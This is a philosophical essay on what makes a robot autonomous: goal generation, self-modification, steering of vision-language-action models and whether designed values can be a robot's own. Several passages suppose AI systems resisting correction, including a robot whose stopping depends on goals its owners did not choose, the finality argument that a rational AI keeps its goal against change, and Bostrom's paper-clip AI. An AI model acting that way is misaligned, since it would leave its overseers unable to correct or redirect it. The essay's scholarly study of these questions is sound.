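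Pfeifer and Scheier can reply that the uncertainty they care about comes from the robot's own history. McFarland's definition excludes the die more directly, since rolling it involves neither motivation nor cognition. Both replies work, but they change the account. If only uncertainty that comes from the robot's experience or motives counts, then those experiences and motives make the robot autonomous, and the designer's ignorance is at most a sign of them.

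Another difficulty is that the robot's autonomy fell from 3 bits to 1 when the designer read the logs. The robot was parked in a corridor at the time, and it seems odd that it could lose autonomy when nothing about it had changed.

If autonomy is a relation, it is less odd that a robot could lose some of it without any change in the robot, just as a woman can stop being the tallest person in a room because someone else walks in. People also have good reason to feel less free when others know more about them, even before anyone uses the information. A salesman who has read a customer's diary can more easily manipulate her, whether or not he tries. But such knowledge only makes someone more open to control. A designer who reads the robot's logs and does nothing has not controlled it, and a measure in bits doesn't distinguish that designer from one who uses the logs to redirect the robot.

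What the designer is uncertain about also matters. Pfeifer describes experiments with Didabots, small robots programmed only to avoid obstacles, in an arena with scattered cubes. Each robot used two sensors, at the front left and front right, and turned away from anything either one detected within about 20 centimetres. A cube straight ahead fell between the sensors, so the robot pushed it along without detecting it. When another cube came into range at the side, the robot turned away and left the two together. Over time the cubes ended up in one or two clusters, with a few left along the walls.

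Nobody could predict exactly where the clusters would form, but Pfeifer could predict with high certainty that there would be one or two. That is enough for a designer who wants a tidy floor, even though the robots' exact paths are uncertain.

### Knowing a state and being able to change it

Knowing B's state is not enough to control B, though Pfeifer and Scheier move quickly from one to the other. An astronomer may know a comet's position and the laws of its motion but be unable to move it. Some crude kinds of control also need hardly any knowledge. A nurse who knows nothing about version 1's program can stop it with the red button on its side. Being able to control a robot is also different from being permitted to. A technician may know how to change the robot's habits and have the tools to do it, while the hospital forbids it.

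The best reply is that A's "access" to B's state was always supposed to include some means of influencing it. The claim is then that someone who has such means can control B more precisely by knowing more. Recent work on robots provides good evidence for this. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are trained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody writes the rules inside such a network, so its designers start out ignorant of much of what happens inside it.

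Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to reduce that ignorance by translating parts of a model's internal activity into the words and other tokens the model works with. They grouped the parts with similar meanings, and some of these groups corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. By adding activity of the right kind while the robot was working, they could change how it moved without retraining the model, both in simulation and with a physical robot arm. Understanding the internal activity gave them a new way to control the robot.

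*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tools to read a model's internal activity and to change it. Its "observers", simple linear formulas, recovered information about the robot's state and actions from the internal activity of four models. To steer the robot, a controller makes the smallest change to that activity that will bring the observer's reading into a chosen range. Being able to read the state doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a case in which "grounding", the connection between a model's internal activity and the scene in front of it, was over 99 per cent decodable, but the part of the model that produces actions was at fault.

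Such steering is often meant to make robots work better. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses it to restore the performance of fully trained models when their tasks change in previously unseen ways. A robot improved this way could need less help from operators while being more open to control by its designers. It would gain weak autonomy but lose independence of the kind Pfeifer and Scheier describe.

Knowing a system's state and laws gives control only to someone who can also work out the consequences. Boden gives an example from computer graphics. The artist Karl Sims wrote a program that evolves images. It shows twenty at a time, and a person picks one to mutate or two to combine for the next twenty. Sims could read the code behind any image, but he couldn't always explain why it produced that picture, or edit it to get a particular effect. Boden adds that Sims could have worked out the explanation if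 the program had made one change at a time.

### Boden's two intuitions

Boden starts from a conflict between two intuitions about self-control. One is that an agent is less autonomous when its environment determines what it does. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant whose path home winds because the ant reacts to each obstacle as it comes, so the ground might seem to determine its route. Most early AI researchers gave their robots internal plans and goals instead. These robots worked slowly, in simple surroundings with flat floors and plain blocks, and an unforeseen detail could stop them.

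The other intuition comes from researchers in "situated robotics", who built robots that, somewhat like ants, had no detailed plans but had bodies and wiring suited to a particular environment. They called these robots autonomous for that reason, and regarded a robot that follows a plan somebody else put into it as a puppet.

A robot with a detailed plan is thus more autonomous than an ant by one intuition and less by the other. Boden reconciles them by arguing that autonomy has several dimensions, and that each intuition picks out a different way of lacking it. She proposes three criteria:

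- how far the agent's responses depend on inner mechanisms shaped by its own history, and not just on its present surroundings;
- how far those mechanisms arose within the agent, as opposed to someone imposing them from outside;
- how far the agent can reflect on them, or change some of them, in the light of its wider interests or the problem at hand.

Simon's ant has little autonomy by the first criterion because its path depends on whatever is in front of it, and the robot with a preset plan has little by the second because a programmer wrote the plan. An agent is most autonomous when it responds to its situation through mechanisms that it developed itself and can revise.

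These criteria work well for the dice and the logs. The die's results don't come from the robot's history, and the robot can't revise how it responds to them, so rolling the die adds nothing to the robot's self-control. Reading the logs doesn't change how the robot does on any of the three criteria. Version 1 with its learned waiting place does fairly well on the first and gets some credit on the second, but it does poorly on the third unless it can reconsider the habit when the ward's needs change.

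The second criterion is the hardest to apply. Boden counts behaviour as self-generated when it emerges from simpler processes and nobody specified it in the design. Her example is a simulated flock of "Boids", each of which keeps its distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' speed and heads for the middle of the group. The flock divides at an obstacle and closes up again on the far side, although none of the rules mentions a flock. But a programmer wrote those rules, and philosophers have argued at length over whether behaviour that follows from someone else's design can be an agent's own.

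On the third criterion, Boden concedes that insect-like robots are little help in understanding conscious deliberation, which many people consider the core of human autonomy. She finds the older planning programs more useful because they solve problems at several levels, and she thinks consciousness involves reflecting at one level on what happens at a lower one.

Boden's three criteria describe how an agent controls itself, but not who else might control it. A robot could do well on all three even if its designer could overwrite everything it had learned. Pfeifer and Scheier's account would cover this case if it included the designer's means of control as well as their knowledge of the robot. To be independent of its designer, a robot needs to meet both tests, because choosing actions by rolling a die can make it hard to control without giving it any control over itself.

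### Riegler's paradox

If independence from the designer goes far enough, it may defeat the purpose of building the robot. Riegler's *The paradox of autonomy* distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A robot with subgoal autonomy, which is roughly weak autonomy, finds its own way to a goal that people have set, as a robotic lawnmower does. A system with "emerging" autonomy develops its own laws for regulating its behaviour, and Riegler expects its goals eventually to be independent of ours.

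Engineers judge a robot by its output, such as the short grass a mowing robot leaves. Riegler argues that animals control their input instead. An animal drinks to get rid of its thirst, much as a thermostat turns off the heating to keep its temperature reading at the right level. An observer sees the drinking but not the thirst, and has to guess the mechanism from the behaviour. Riegler illustrates how hard this is with a sealed box that has four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs. Each of the 16 combinations of input and internal state could lead to any of the four outputs, so the box could be wired in 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, ways. Riegler thinks engineers cope by treating complicated systems as if the same input always produced the same output.

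The argument then draws on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that the effect of an outside event on a living system depends on the system's own structure. An instruction can trigger a change in such a system but can't specify what the change will be. People want household robots to be more autonomous because people are unpredictable and nobody can program for everything they do. But a robot with full emerging autonomy would no longer be open to instruction, so people couldn't rely on it to serve them. Riegler concludes that the paradox threatens Pfeifer and Scheier's aim of "building an agent for a particular task".

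Riegler considers whether people could manage autonomous robots as they have managed domesticated animals. People now ride horses, which were once wild, but the biologist Jared Diamond, whom Riegler cites, counted only 14 successful domestications among 148 species of mammal. The other species failed at least one of six conditions, such as having a calm temperament, being willing to breed in captivity, or living in a hierarchy that a human can take over. Robots share no ancestry with us and might meet none of these conditions.

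The paradox is weaker than Riegler suggests. If Maturana is right, a nurse who asks a human porter for linen also only triggers a change in him, and he still brings the linen. Instruction requires a reliable enough response, not the power to specify what happens inside someone. The porter's goals, which include keeping his job, give him reasons to respond. An agent with independent goals can cooperate when its goals overlap with ours or when we have something to offer it.

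Riegler's more serious point is that a robot's goals might be so unlike ours that we would have nothing to offer it. Today's robots don't settle this, because they pursue the tasks they are given. Vision-language-action models follow written instructions without anything like a human body or ancestry, but people trained them to do so. Version 3, which lines up wheelchairs outside the chapel for its own purposes, would test Riegler's point. The hospital could ask it to stop, but whether it stopped would depend on goals the hospital had not chosen.

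## What would it take for a robot to set its own goals?

Version 3, the hospital robot that lines up wheelchairs for its own purposes, is imaginary. To build it, engineers would need a mechanism that produces goals as well as one that pursues them. They would also have to decide when a goal counts as the robot's own.

### Self-regulating or self-governing?

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that roboticists and AI researchers used "autonomous" loosely, without a single shared meaning, and only for distinctions that other words already expressed better. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, by contrast, autonomy means making one's own laws, an idea closely related to having one's own identity.

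A thermostat regulates itself by keeping a room at 20 degrees, but someone else chose that temperature. Smithers argued that robots would have to make their own laws to cope with environments like ours, where the overall layout is stable but details change constantly and new situations keep arising. This claim looks too strong so far, because Waymo's cars deal with unfamiliar situations in city traffic, with some remote help, while their passengers still choose the destinations.

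### The definition in ISO/IEC 22989

One current standard does mention goals. Standard 22989, a vocabulary for AI in general from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an autonomous system as one that can change its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes this definition.

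Standard 22989 requires a robot to be able to change either where it works or what it is for, so it doesn't strictly require goal-setting. Most robots can't change either. A robot vacuum cleaner that extended its rounds from the flat to the stairwell without being told to would qualify, even if it only ever cleaned floors. Version 1 met the definition in ISO's robot vocabulary almost perfectly for a year, but it isn't autonomous at all under 22989, because the hospital fixed both where it works and what it is for.

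The definition appears to conflict with another in the same standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which describes an AI system as producing outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An autonomous AI system would then serve objectives that people defined and might also be able to change its goal. The two definitions are consistent if people supply the starting objectives and the system can replace them later. They are also consistent if the system can change only the steps towards those objectives, but then autonomy would be little more than planning.

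bidt notes that the definition contradicts several others that treat goals as given. In one of these, from an expert forum of the German academy acatech, an autonomous system reaches a predetermined goal without human control or detailed programming. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the 22989 definition as an example of autonomy in the sense of "absence of human oversight", which leaves out the part about goals.

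### Motivations that produce goals

Luck and colleagues describe how a machine could generate goals. They distinguish a goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about, from a motivation, which is a standing desire or preference that gives the agent a reason to adopt goals. In their example, greed is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

In one theory of agency, anything that serves a goal is an agent, even if the goal is someone else's. A knife is an agent while somebody cuts a steak with it. An autonomous agent also has motivations and generates its own goals from them. Such agents are necessary in the theory because goals that pass from one agent to another have to start somewhere.

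Luck and colleagues write a motivation as ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is a number for its strength, and *b* is true if the strength is fixed and false if it varies. A motivation can take control when its strength exceeds a threshold, or when it is the strongest. The agent then searches a store of known goals for the one that would best satisfy its motivations, skipping goals that it already has or that conflict with its existing ones.

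Engineers could follow this plan to build something like version 3. Suppose they give a robot two motivations of variable strength, hunger and tidiness, and a threshold of 0.6. Hunger rises by 0.1 an hour until the robot charges, and tidiness rises by 0.1 each time the robot passes an abandoned wheelchair. The store holds three goals: charging the battery, pushing one chair against a wall (which lowers tidiness by 0.1), and lining up six chairs outside the chapel (which lowers it by 0.6).

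| Time | Hunger | Tidiness | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm | 0.2 | 0.1 | Adopts no goal, because neither motivation exceeds 0.6 |
| 1 am, after passing six chairs | 0.5 | 0.7 | Adopts the goal of lining up the chairs |
| 3 am, with the chairs lined up | 0.7 | 0.1 | Adopts the goal of charging |

Nobody ordered the robot to move chairs at 1 am, and the chairs alone weren't enough to make it do so. If it had missed a charge and its hunger had been 0.9, then under a rule that the strongest motivation wins, it would have gone past the same six chairs to the charger.

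If a chair jams in a doorway and the robot has to call the remote worker, it is still pursuing its own goal, so for Luck and colleagues it is no less autonomous in the strong sense. An agent can even generate the goal of submitting to someone else's authority if that serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert.

Such a robot is harder to employ because, in this theory, an autonomous agent adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves its own motivations. A nurse who asks the tidy robot for linen won't get any, because fetching linen satisfies neither hunger nor tidiness. The designers could add ⟨helpfulness, 0.8, true⟩, a motivation with a constant strength of 0.8. If the robot acts on its strongest motivation, it will fetch linen whenever someone has asked for it, unless hunger or tidiness rises above 0.8. If a request had been waiting at 1 am, the robot would have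 fetched linen instead of moving the chairs.

Luck and colleagues hold that, by definition, nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but that its designers can choose motivations that guide it from within. They still warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in military uses such as the control of tanks or missiles.

### Own goals and new goals

A robot can easily qualify as having a motivation that generates goals. Version 1 drives to a charger when its battery runs low. If a low battery counts as hunger, version 1 generates a goal from a motivation and is strongly autonomous by this standard, even though it has never chosen a destination.

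Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, ask why a dog seems autonomous and a chess computer doesn't, even though people need intelligence to play chess. They reject unpredictability as the answer, since they assume that dogs and computers are both deterministic. The difference, in their view, is that the computer may generate many subgoals, but they all serve the single goal of winning at chess. They argue that an autonomous system needs at least two top-level goals, which are not steps towards anything else, and must be able to choose between them.

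Version 1 charges only to keep delivering, so it has one top-level goal and fails this test. The tidy robot passes if it would charge even with no chairs left to move.

Covrigaru and Lindsay also argue that a system's own goals don't have to be new. Someone who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both goals existed beforehand. By this standard the tidy robot's goals are its own, although its designers put the chapel goal in the store. But version 3 adopts goals that no designer programmed, so it would also need a way to add goals to the store.

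### What self-modification adds

The tidy robot can't change its motivations either. In the 2025 model by Yamada, strong autonomy depends on an ability of this kind. The model has three levels:

- Core functions allow a system to perceive, remember, describe its situation and move. With these alone, it reacts to its surroundings but lacks coherence.
- An evaluation function combines what the system perceives with what it remembers, and selects an action that fits the situation. This makes the system weakly autonomous.
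- A self-modification function can restructure both the core functions and the evaluation function, including the system's goals. This makes it strongly autonomous.

The tidy robot's evaluation function compares 0.7 for tidiness with 0.5 for hunger. If the robot could modify itself, it could make tidiness rise more slowly because nurses undo its work every morning. It could also replace tidiness with a preference for quiet corridors.

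Yamada argues that current reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, doesn't provide this ability because designers usually set the reward in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but researchers typically use it to estimate what humans value. It doesn't let a machine reassess its own values.

The model groups improved skills and new goals under the same function. A robot that rebuilt only its vision software would modify itself without setting any goals, so self-modification isn't enough for strong autonomy. Yamada also doesn't specify what would guide a change of goals. If the robot drops tidiness because of some other value, that value has determined the choice, but if it does so for no reason, the change looks more like a fault.

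### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

Writers on the long-term future of AI commonly hold that a rational machine would never change its final goal, the goal that everything else it does is meant to serve. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls the case for this view the "finality argument". Its supporters include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

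The argument begins with the claim that a rational agent needs a well-defined final goal, because otherwise it would have no grounds for choosing one action over another. The agent evaluates every action by its current goal, including the action of changing that goal. Giving up a goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will keep the final goal it started with.

Suppose a robot's final goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, and it expects to make 10,000 next year. If it switched its goal to lining up wheelchairs, it would expect to make 200 deliveries and line up 5,000 chairs. The robot compares these outcomes before switching, when it counts only deliveries, so it would keep its goal even if it were able to change it. A more intelligent robot would make the same choice, because it would only predict the loss of deliveries more accurately.

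An AI that persists in the goal it was given is worrying if the goal is bad. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI whose makers gave it the goal of producing paper clips, and it turns the whole universe into them. But the same persistence is reassuring if people can give an AI a good goal, such as serving humanity.

Totschnig first considers two objections that the argument's supporters can answer plausibly. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, for example by giving up a political cause for family life, so machines might too. The supporters reply that such people never had a well-defined final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences that prevail at different times. The other is that an intelligent agent would reconsider an absurd goal. The supporters reply that an AI may think so differently from us that it wouldn't find the goal absurd.

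Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world, because what the agent takes the goal to mean depends on that understanding. The philosopher Steve Petersen asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when all the paper, and everyone who could clip it, has been turned into such objects. An AI that decides it doesn't will not turn most of the universe into them.

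More precise wording can't fully solve this problem. The definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, so it depends on physical theory. If that theory turned out to be wrong, the AI would be like a chemist today who was given orders that mention phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. The chemist could treat the orders as impossible to follow or try to work out what their author would have wanted if better informed.

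This is a good reason to doubt that designers can predict what an AI will do with the goal they give it, but a weaker reason to think that the AI would choose its own goals. A porter told to keep the wards supplied may come to believe that this includes books as well as bandages. His employer didn't expect that interpretation, but the porter is still trying to follow his instructions. Totschnig counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because the agent determines what its goal will actually be. That is reasonable if the practical concern is control, but the agent has still interpreted a goal rather than chosen one.

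Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding affects whether it accepts its goal as valid. An AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and would adopt only goals that were valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will. Totschnig argues that, whichever the source is, we should expect the AI to change its original goal when it finds values there.

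Supporters of the finality argument can agree that the AI would know all this but deny that the knowledge would affect its choices. The delivery robot could write an excellent essay on what justifies a goal and then go back to maximising deliveries. Its conclusions about value would change its behaviour only if its design connected them to how it selects actions. Totschnig assumes that any AI with this understanding would have that connection. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether recognising that something is good is enough to motivate anyone, and this part of the dispute about AI depends on the same question.

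When Totschnig wrote, a self-driving car couldn't learn about anything beyond road traffic. Some robots now use language models that can discuss where values come from, but these robots still carry out the tasks people give them. This is limited evidence that understanding isn't enough for a robot to set its own goals, since developers also train these models to follow instructions.

The finality argument also has a questionable premise, that one fixed goal governs everything the agent does. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020), a reply to Totschnig, points out that many AI systems don't work this way. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips, and the system need not have a final goal. A system with little time may accept an action that is good enough, and one that takes account of risk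 may reject the action with the highest expected score. Systems like these might sometimes choose to alter their goals.

Dennis adds that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal could therefore still change it by mistake. This is true, but it doesn't help the case for strong autonomy, because a robot that accidentally corrupts its goal hasn't chosen a new one.

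The finality argument works well for the kind of agent it describes, but engineers don't have to build that kind. Totschnig aims to show that a machine can have strong autonomy, which requires only that someone could build a robot whose conclusions about value affect its goals. The stronger claim that any general AI would revise its goals depends on the disputed premise that understanding is enough to motivate an agent.

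### Robots that generate their own tasks

Some robots already generate tasks for themselves, usually to learn. Many rely on intrinsic motivation, in which the reward comes from the robot's own learning rather than from completing an assigned job. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes methods that reward an agent for encountering things it failed to predict, or for making progress in learning. In intrinsically motivated goal exploration, agents generate goals, select among them and practise achieving them.

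In an influential 2013 experiment of this kind, Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer tested their method on a many-jointed arm learning to reach, a four-legged robot learning to walk in any direction, and an arm learning to control a fishing rod with a flexible line. The robots set themselves targets, such as a point to reach, and favoured the kinds of target on which they were improving fastest. They learned more efficiently this way than with random targets. The robots chose the individual targets, but the researchers decided what could be a target and that the robots should judge targets by improvement.

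AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in early 2024, used language models to propose tasks for robots in office buildings. One model described what a robot's camera showed, and another generated possible tasks involving the objects there. The system then filtered out tasks that were unsafe or too difficult, partly using written rules that the developers called a "robot constitution". It directed about 20 robots at a time and collected about 77,000 attempts at tasks, some of them with a person operating the robot. Nobody had to write each task in advance, but Google wrote the rules and set the overall aim of collecting varied training data.

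*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) presents RATS, a system that invents tasks as a form of play. A language model proposes tasks based on the objects in view, the skills the robot has learned and a record of its failures. A team of AI agents writes code to perform each task, and the system uses feedback on failed attempts to try again. It saves successful behaviours in a library and later uses them on tasks that people set.

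RATS favours tasks that are novel but not too difficult. To measure novelty, it counts the previous attempts, *N*, at each combination of object and skill in the task and calculates 1/√(*N* + 1). The task's novelty is the average of these values. Suppose a task involves grasping a cup and pouring from it, and the robot has tried to grasp cups three times but never to pour from one. Grasping scores 1/√4 = 0.5 and pouring scores 1/√1 = 1, so the task's novelty is 0.75. After 99 attempts at each, the novelty would be 0.1. RATS also favours tasks with a success rate of about one half, so it tends to avoid trivial and impossible ones.

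The language model supplies goals, as the store of goals does in the theory by Luck and colleagues, but nobody has to list them in advance. A robot like this could come up with the goal of lining up wheelchairs even if no designer had thought of it. But people wrote the formula for novelty and chose the preferred success rate, and RATS can't decide that novelty isn't worth pursuing.

In *CHASE* (2026), the robot has a lot of freedom in how it carries out a task, but its curiosity still serves that task. When questions about the task remain unresolved, the system ranks possible investigations by the information they would provide, the new abilities they would lead to and the resources they would require. If an investigation requires a skill the robot lacks, the robot explores within set limits, refines what it has tried, and adds the skill only after a separate test. The new skill can make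 further investigations possible. For example, a robot that has to fetch a spoon might learn to open drawers so that it can look inside them. The developers tested the system on manipulation tasks in simulation and with real robots.

*tinyDSM* (2026) is a framework for millirobots, which are very small and have little computing power. The robot explores how it can move and gradually develops basic motions into more complex skills, continually evaluating how effective they are. The developers want it to operate "without a predetermined goal". Nobody has to assign it a skill to learn, but the framework still includes a way of evaluating skills, which the robot uses to tell whether it is making progress.

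*Is this machine playing?* (2026) investigates what a capable AI agent does when no reward, checking program or curriculum indicates at runtime which activities are worth pursuing. A 2025 system by Nachkov and colleagues included a stage that prompted a language agent to propose its own tasks. In the 2026 experiment, nobody prompts the agent to generate tasks or play. The researchers place it in a world that didn't exist during its training and observe whether it does so anyway. They then examine the effects by giving it goals it hasn't seen before and editing its written memory.

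This design tests goal-setting better than the others because no one tells the agent to invent tasks. Its training could still explain why it does, since a model trained on human writing has processed many descriptions of people exploring and playing and may reproduce what they do.

### Do fixed motivations only move the designer's choice up a level?

In all these systems, people supplied something that influences which goals the robot adopts, such as a formula for novelty, a measure of improvement or the training of a language model. One could object that the designer is still giving orders, only more general ones. The tidy robot's designer in effect tells it to be tidy, rather than to move six chairs to the chapel.

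The objection is partly right. Totschnig holds that an agent with a predetermined goal it can't change isn't fully autonomous, however general that goal is. Smithers would presumably say that the tidy robot regulates itself by a law someone else made.

But it matters how general the order is. A designer can give a robot a motivation to tidy without knowing that the hospital has wheelchairs or a chapel, and two robots with the same motivations could soon be pursuing different goals. Dennis describes an AI with the fixed goal of serving humanity, which makes paper clips until there are enough and then turns to something else that people need. Many people would call it fully autonomous, and Dennis thinks it isn't clear that they would be wrong.

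The objection also leads to a regress. A robot needs some basis for choosing its motivations. If that basis is another motivation, the same problem arises, and if there is no basis, the choice is arbitrary. The self-modification that Yamada describes can't avoid this, because a robot has to start with some motivation before it can modify itself. People don't choose to be born with hunger or curiosity either, so if strong autonomy meant choosing all of one's motivations, no human would have it.

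A more reasonable requirement is that the robot be able to revise any of its motivations in light of the others, though never all of them at once. If the tidy robot could do this, it might give tidiness less weight because its tidying causes complaints, and later reconsider how much complaints should matter. RATS and the tidy robot don't meet this requirement, because they change their goals without reconsidering the standards they use to select them. The requirement is similar to Boden's third criterion of autonomy, an agent's ability to reflect on its own mechanisms and change some of them.

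The finality argument doesn't show that such a robot is impossible, because the robot would have no single final goal to protect. A designer would still supply its first motivations. This may matter if an agent's values need the right kind of history to be its own, as the work of the cognitive scientist Pim Haselager suggests. Even if the robot's goals were its own, it would still need the hospital's permission to move the wheelchairs.

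## Can a robot's choices be its own if someone built it to make them?

The tidy robot lines up wheelchairs outside the chapel without an order from anyone, but its designers gave it the hunger and tidiness it acts on. One could describe the act as the robot's own choice or as a delayed effect of its designers' choices.

Outside causes alone don't show that a robot's choices aren't its own, because human choices have outside causes too. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. They need some other way to tell when a choice is someone's own. To find one, philosophers and roboticists have considered what agents think of their own desires, how they acquired those desires, what their bodies need, and whether they act for reasons.

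### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates the craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad to have it. They have the same first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, but different second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt held that the reluctant addict is a bystander to his craving, whereas the willing addict makes it his own by endorsing it.

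*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes a similar account by Gerald Dworkin. For Dworkin, an autonomous person can reflect critically on their first-order desires and either endorse them or revise them to suit their higher-order values.

The tidy robot has no attitude towards its tidiness, so by both accounts its choices are not its own. Engineers could give it something resembling such an attitude. Suppose a new routine counts the week's complaints every Sunday and, if there are more than three, halves the amount each abandoned chair adds to tidiness, from 0.1 to 0.05. Starting from 0.1, tidiness would then pass the threshold of 0.6 at the eleventh chair instead of the sixth. The routine changes a first-order preference in light of a higher-order preference for few complaints, which seems to fit Dworkin's definition.

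Few people would call this critical reflection. Dworkin's account presumably requires the robot to understand what tidiness is good for and to weigh it against other things it cares about. Talking fluently about its goals wouldn't be enough unless the talk affected which goals it pursued. The account therefore excludes the tidy robot, and probably every current robot, but not robots in principle.

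Critics have long questioned the authority of second-order desires. The robot's preference for few complaints came from its designers, just as its preference for tidiness did. Requiring a third-order preference to endorse the preference for few complaints starts the same regress as requiring a robot to choose all its motivations. Frankfurt replied that an agent can commit itself to a desire so decisively that there is no point in asking about higher-order desires.

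This stops the regress but doesn't explain where the commitment came from, and Frankfurt didn't think that mattered. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether anyone could design a moral agent, quotes his view that what counts is "what we are, rather than the history of our development". Frankfurt saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. On his view, a designer could install both the desires and the endorsement of them.

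### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses an example to test whether endorsing one's own values is enough for autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann. He then has brainwashers install those values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and she approves of her new life when she reflects critically on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect.

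Hakli and Mäkelä apply this example to robots. Philosophers often argue that robots lack some capacity that autonomy requires, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. To avoid this exchange, Hakli and Mäkelä assume that engineers have already built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot may still not be autonomous, because its makers gave it those values much as the brainwashers gave Beth hers.

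Beth had earlier values for the brainwashers to erase, but a new robot has none. Mele's theory covers agents without earlier values with the idea of compulsion. A person holds a value under compulsion if their psychology prevents them from bringing about conditions in which they could give it up or greatly weaken it. Unless they arranged this themselves, the value isn't authentically theirs. Mele imagines a devil that creates an agent with such values, along with reasons for identifying with them. The devil doesn't override any earlier values, but Mele still regards the new ones as compelled.

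Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward function, the formula for the reward, which they regard as something like a desire. Because other people wrote the function and the robot can't get rid of it, they conclude that the desire is compelled and that the robot isn't responsible for what this desire makes it do.

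Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question his aims, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible for a man, but they wonder whether anyone could even imagine it happening to a robot.

### Don't parents do the same?

People don't choose their genes or upbringing, so one could argue that if engineered values can't be a robot's own, inherited and taught values can't be a person's own. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the answer depends on the kind of outside influence. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic universe if its choices result from its authentic goals and values.

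*Artificial Moral Agency* argues that this reply misses the point, because the critics can agree that outside causes are compatible with autonomy. They claim that no relevant difference in history separates a designed agent from an ordinary human. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, for example, thinks that Beth's kind of history undermines responsibility, but that if neuroscientists program a man's reasoning from the start, the resulting mechanisms can still be his own.

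Mele's view of designed agents also supports Hakli and Mäkelä less than they suggest. In another of his examples, a goddess called Diana makes a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act decades later. Mele expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and morally responsible. Ernie differs from the devil's creature because he grows up without compelled values. In Mele's theory, it matters less whether someone designed an agent than whether the agent can shed the values it was given.

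Hakli and Mäkelä point out that Mele doesn't require compulsion to come from another agent. If a value that an agent can't shed is inauthentic whatever its source, then hunger is as inauthentic in a human as a reward function is in a robot. Taken strictly, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would rule out autonomy for every possible robot, but it would also threaten the autonomy of every human.

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) takes a more moderate view. People may be unable to shed some desires, such as those for food and warmth, but these are only one part of a rich mental life, and people can shed many others. Bales is concerned with future AIs that matter morally and want only to serve humans, so they would have no other desire that could lead them to question their servitude. An AI with a wider range of desires, many of which it could shed, might be autonomous even if its makers had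 ensured that it served people to some extent.

On this reading, a robot with a fixed hunger and many revisable values would be in roughly the same position as a human. The tidy robot with helpfulness fixed at 0.8 would not, because it can't revise any of its motivations.

Bales prefers a different explanation, that some influences undermine autonomy because they show a lack of respect for someone's agency. A maker who creates a mind to be a tool can show this disrespect, while evolution and the laws of physics can't. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends designing robots that want to serve. Elsewhere, Petersen points to labradors, which people have bred to enjoy retrieving. Bales answers that a labrador has plenty of desires that don't depend on what people want, and that it often wants to keep fetching after its owner wants to stop.

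### Tracing an action to its source

*Artificial Moral Agency* proposes another way to distinguish design from upbringing. An agent does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what it does. The causal source, a notion introduced by the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is roughly the factor most strongly and reliably related to the action across different circumstances. If a woman decides to go home and goes, her decision is normally the source, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper is the source.

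Parents influence their children, but rarely so reliably that they are the source of most of what the children do as adults. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth may be an exception, and people do doubt whether such a person is autonomous.

By this test, some designed robots could be autonomous. If a designer keeps adjusting a robot until it lines up chairs outside the chapel in any hospital, the designer is the source of that behaviour. A designer who gives a robot only a general preference for tidiness is less closely connected to what it does in a particular hospital.

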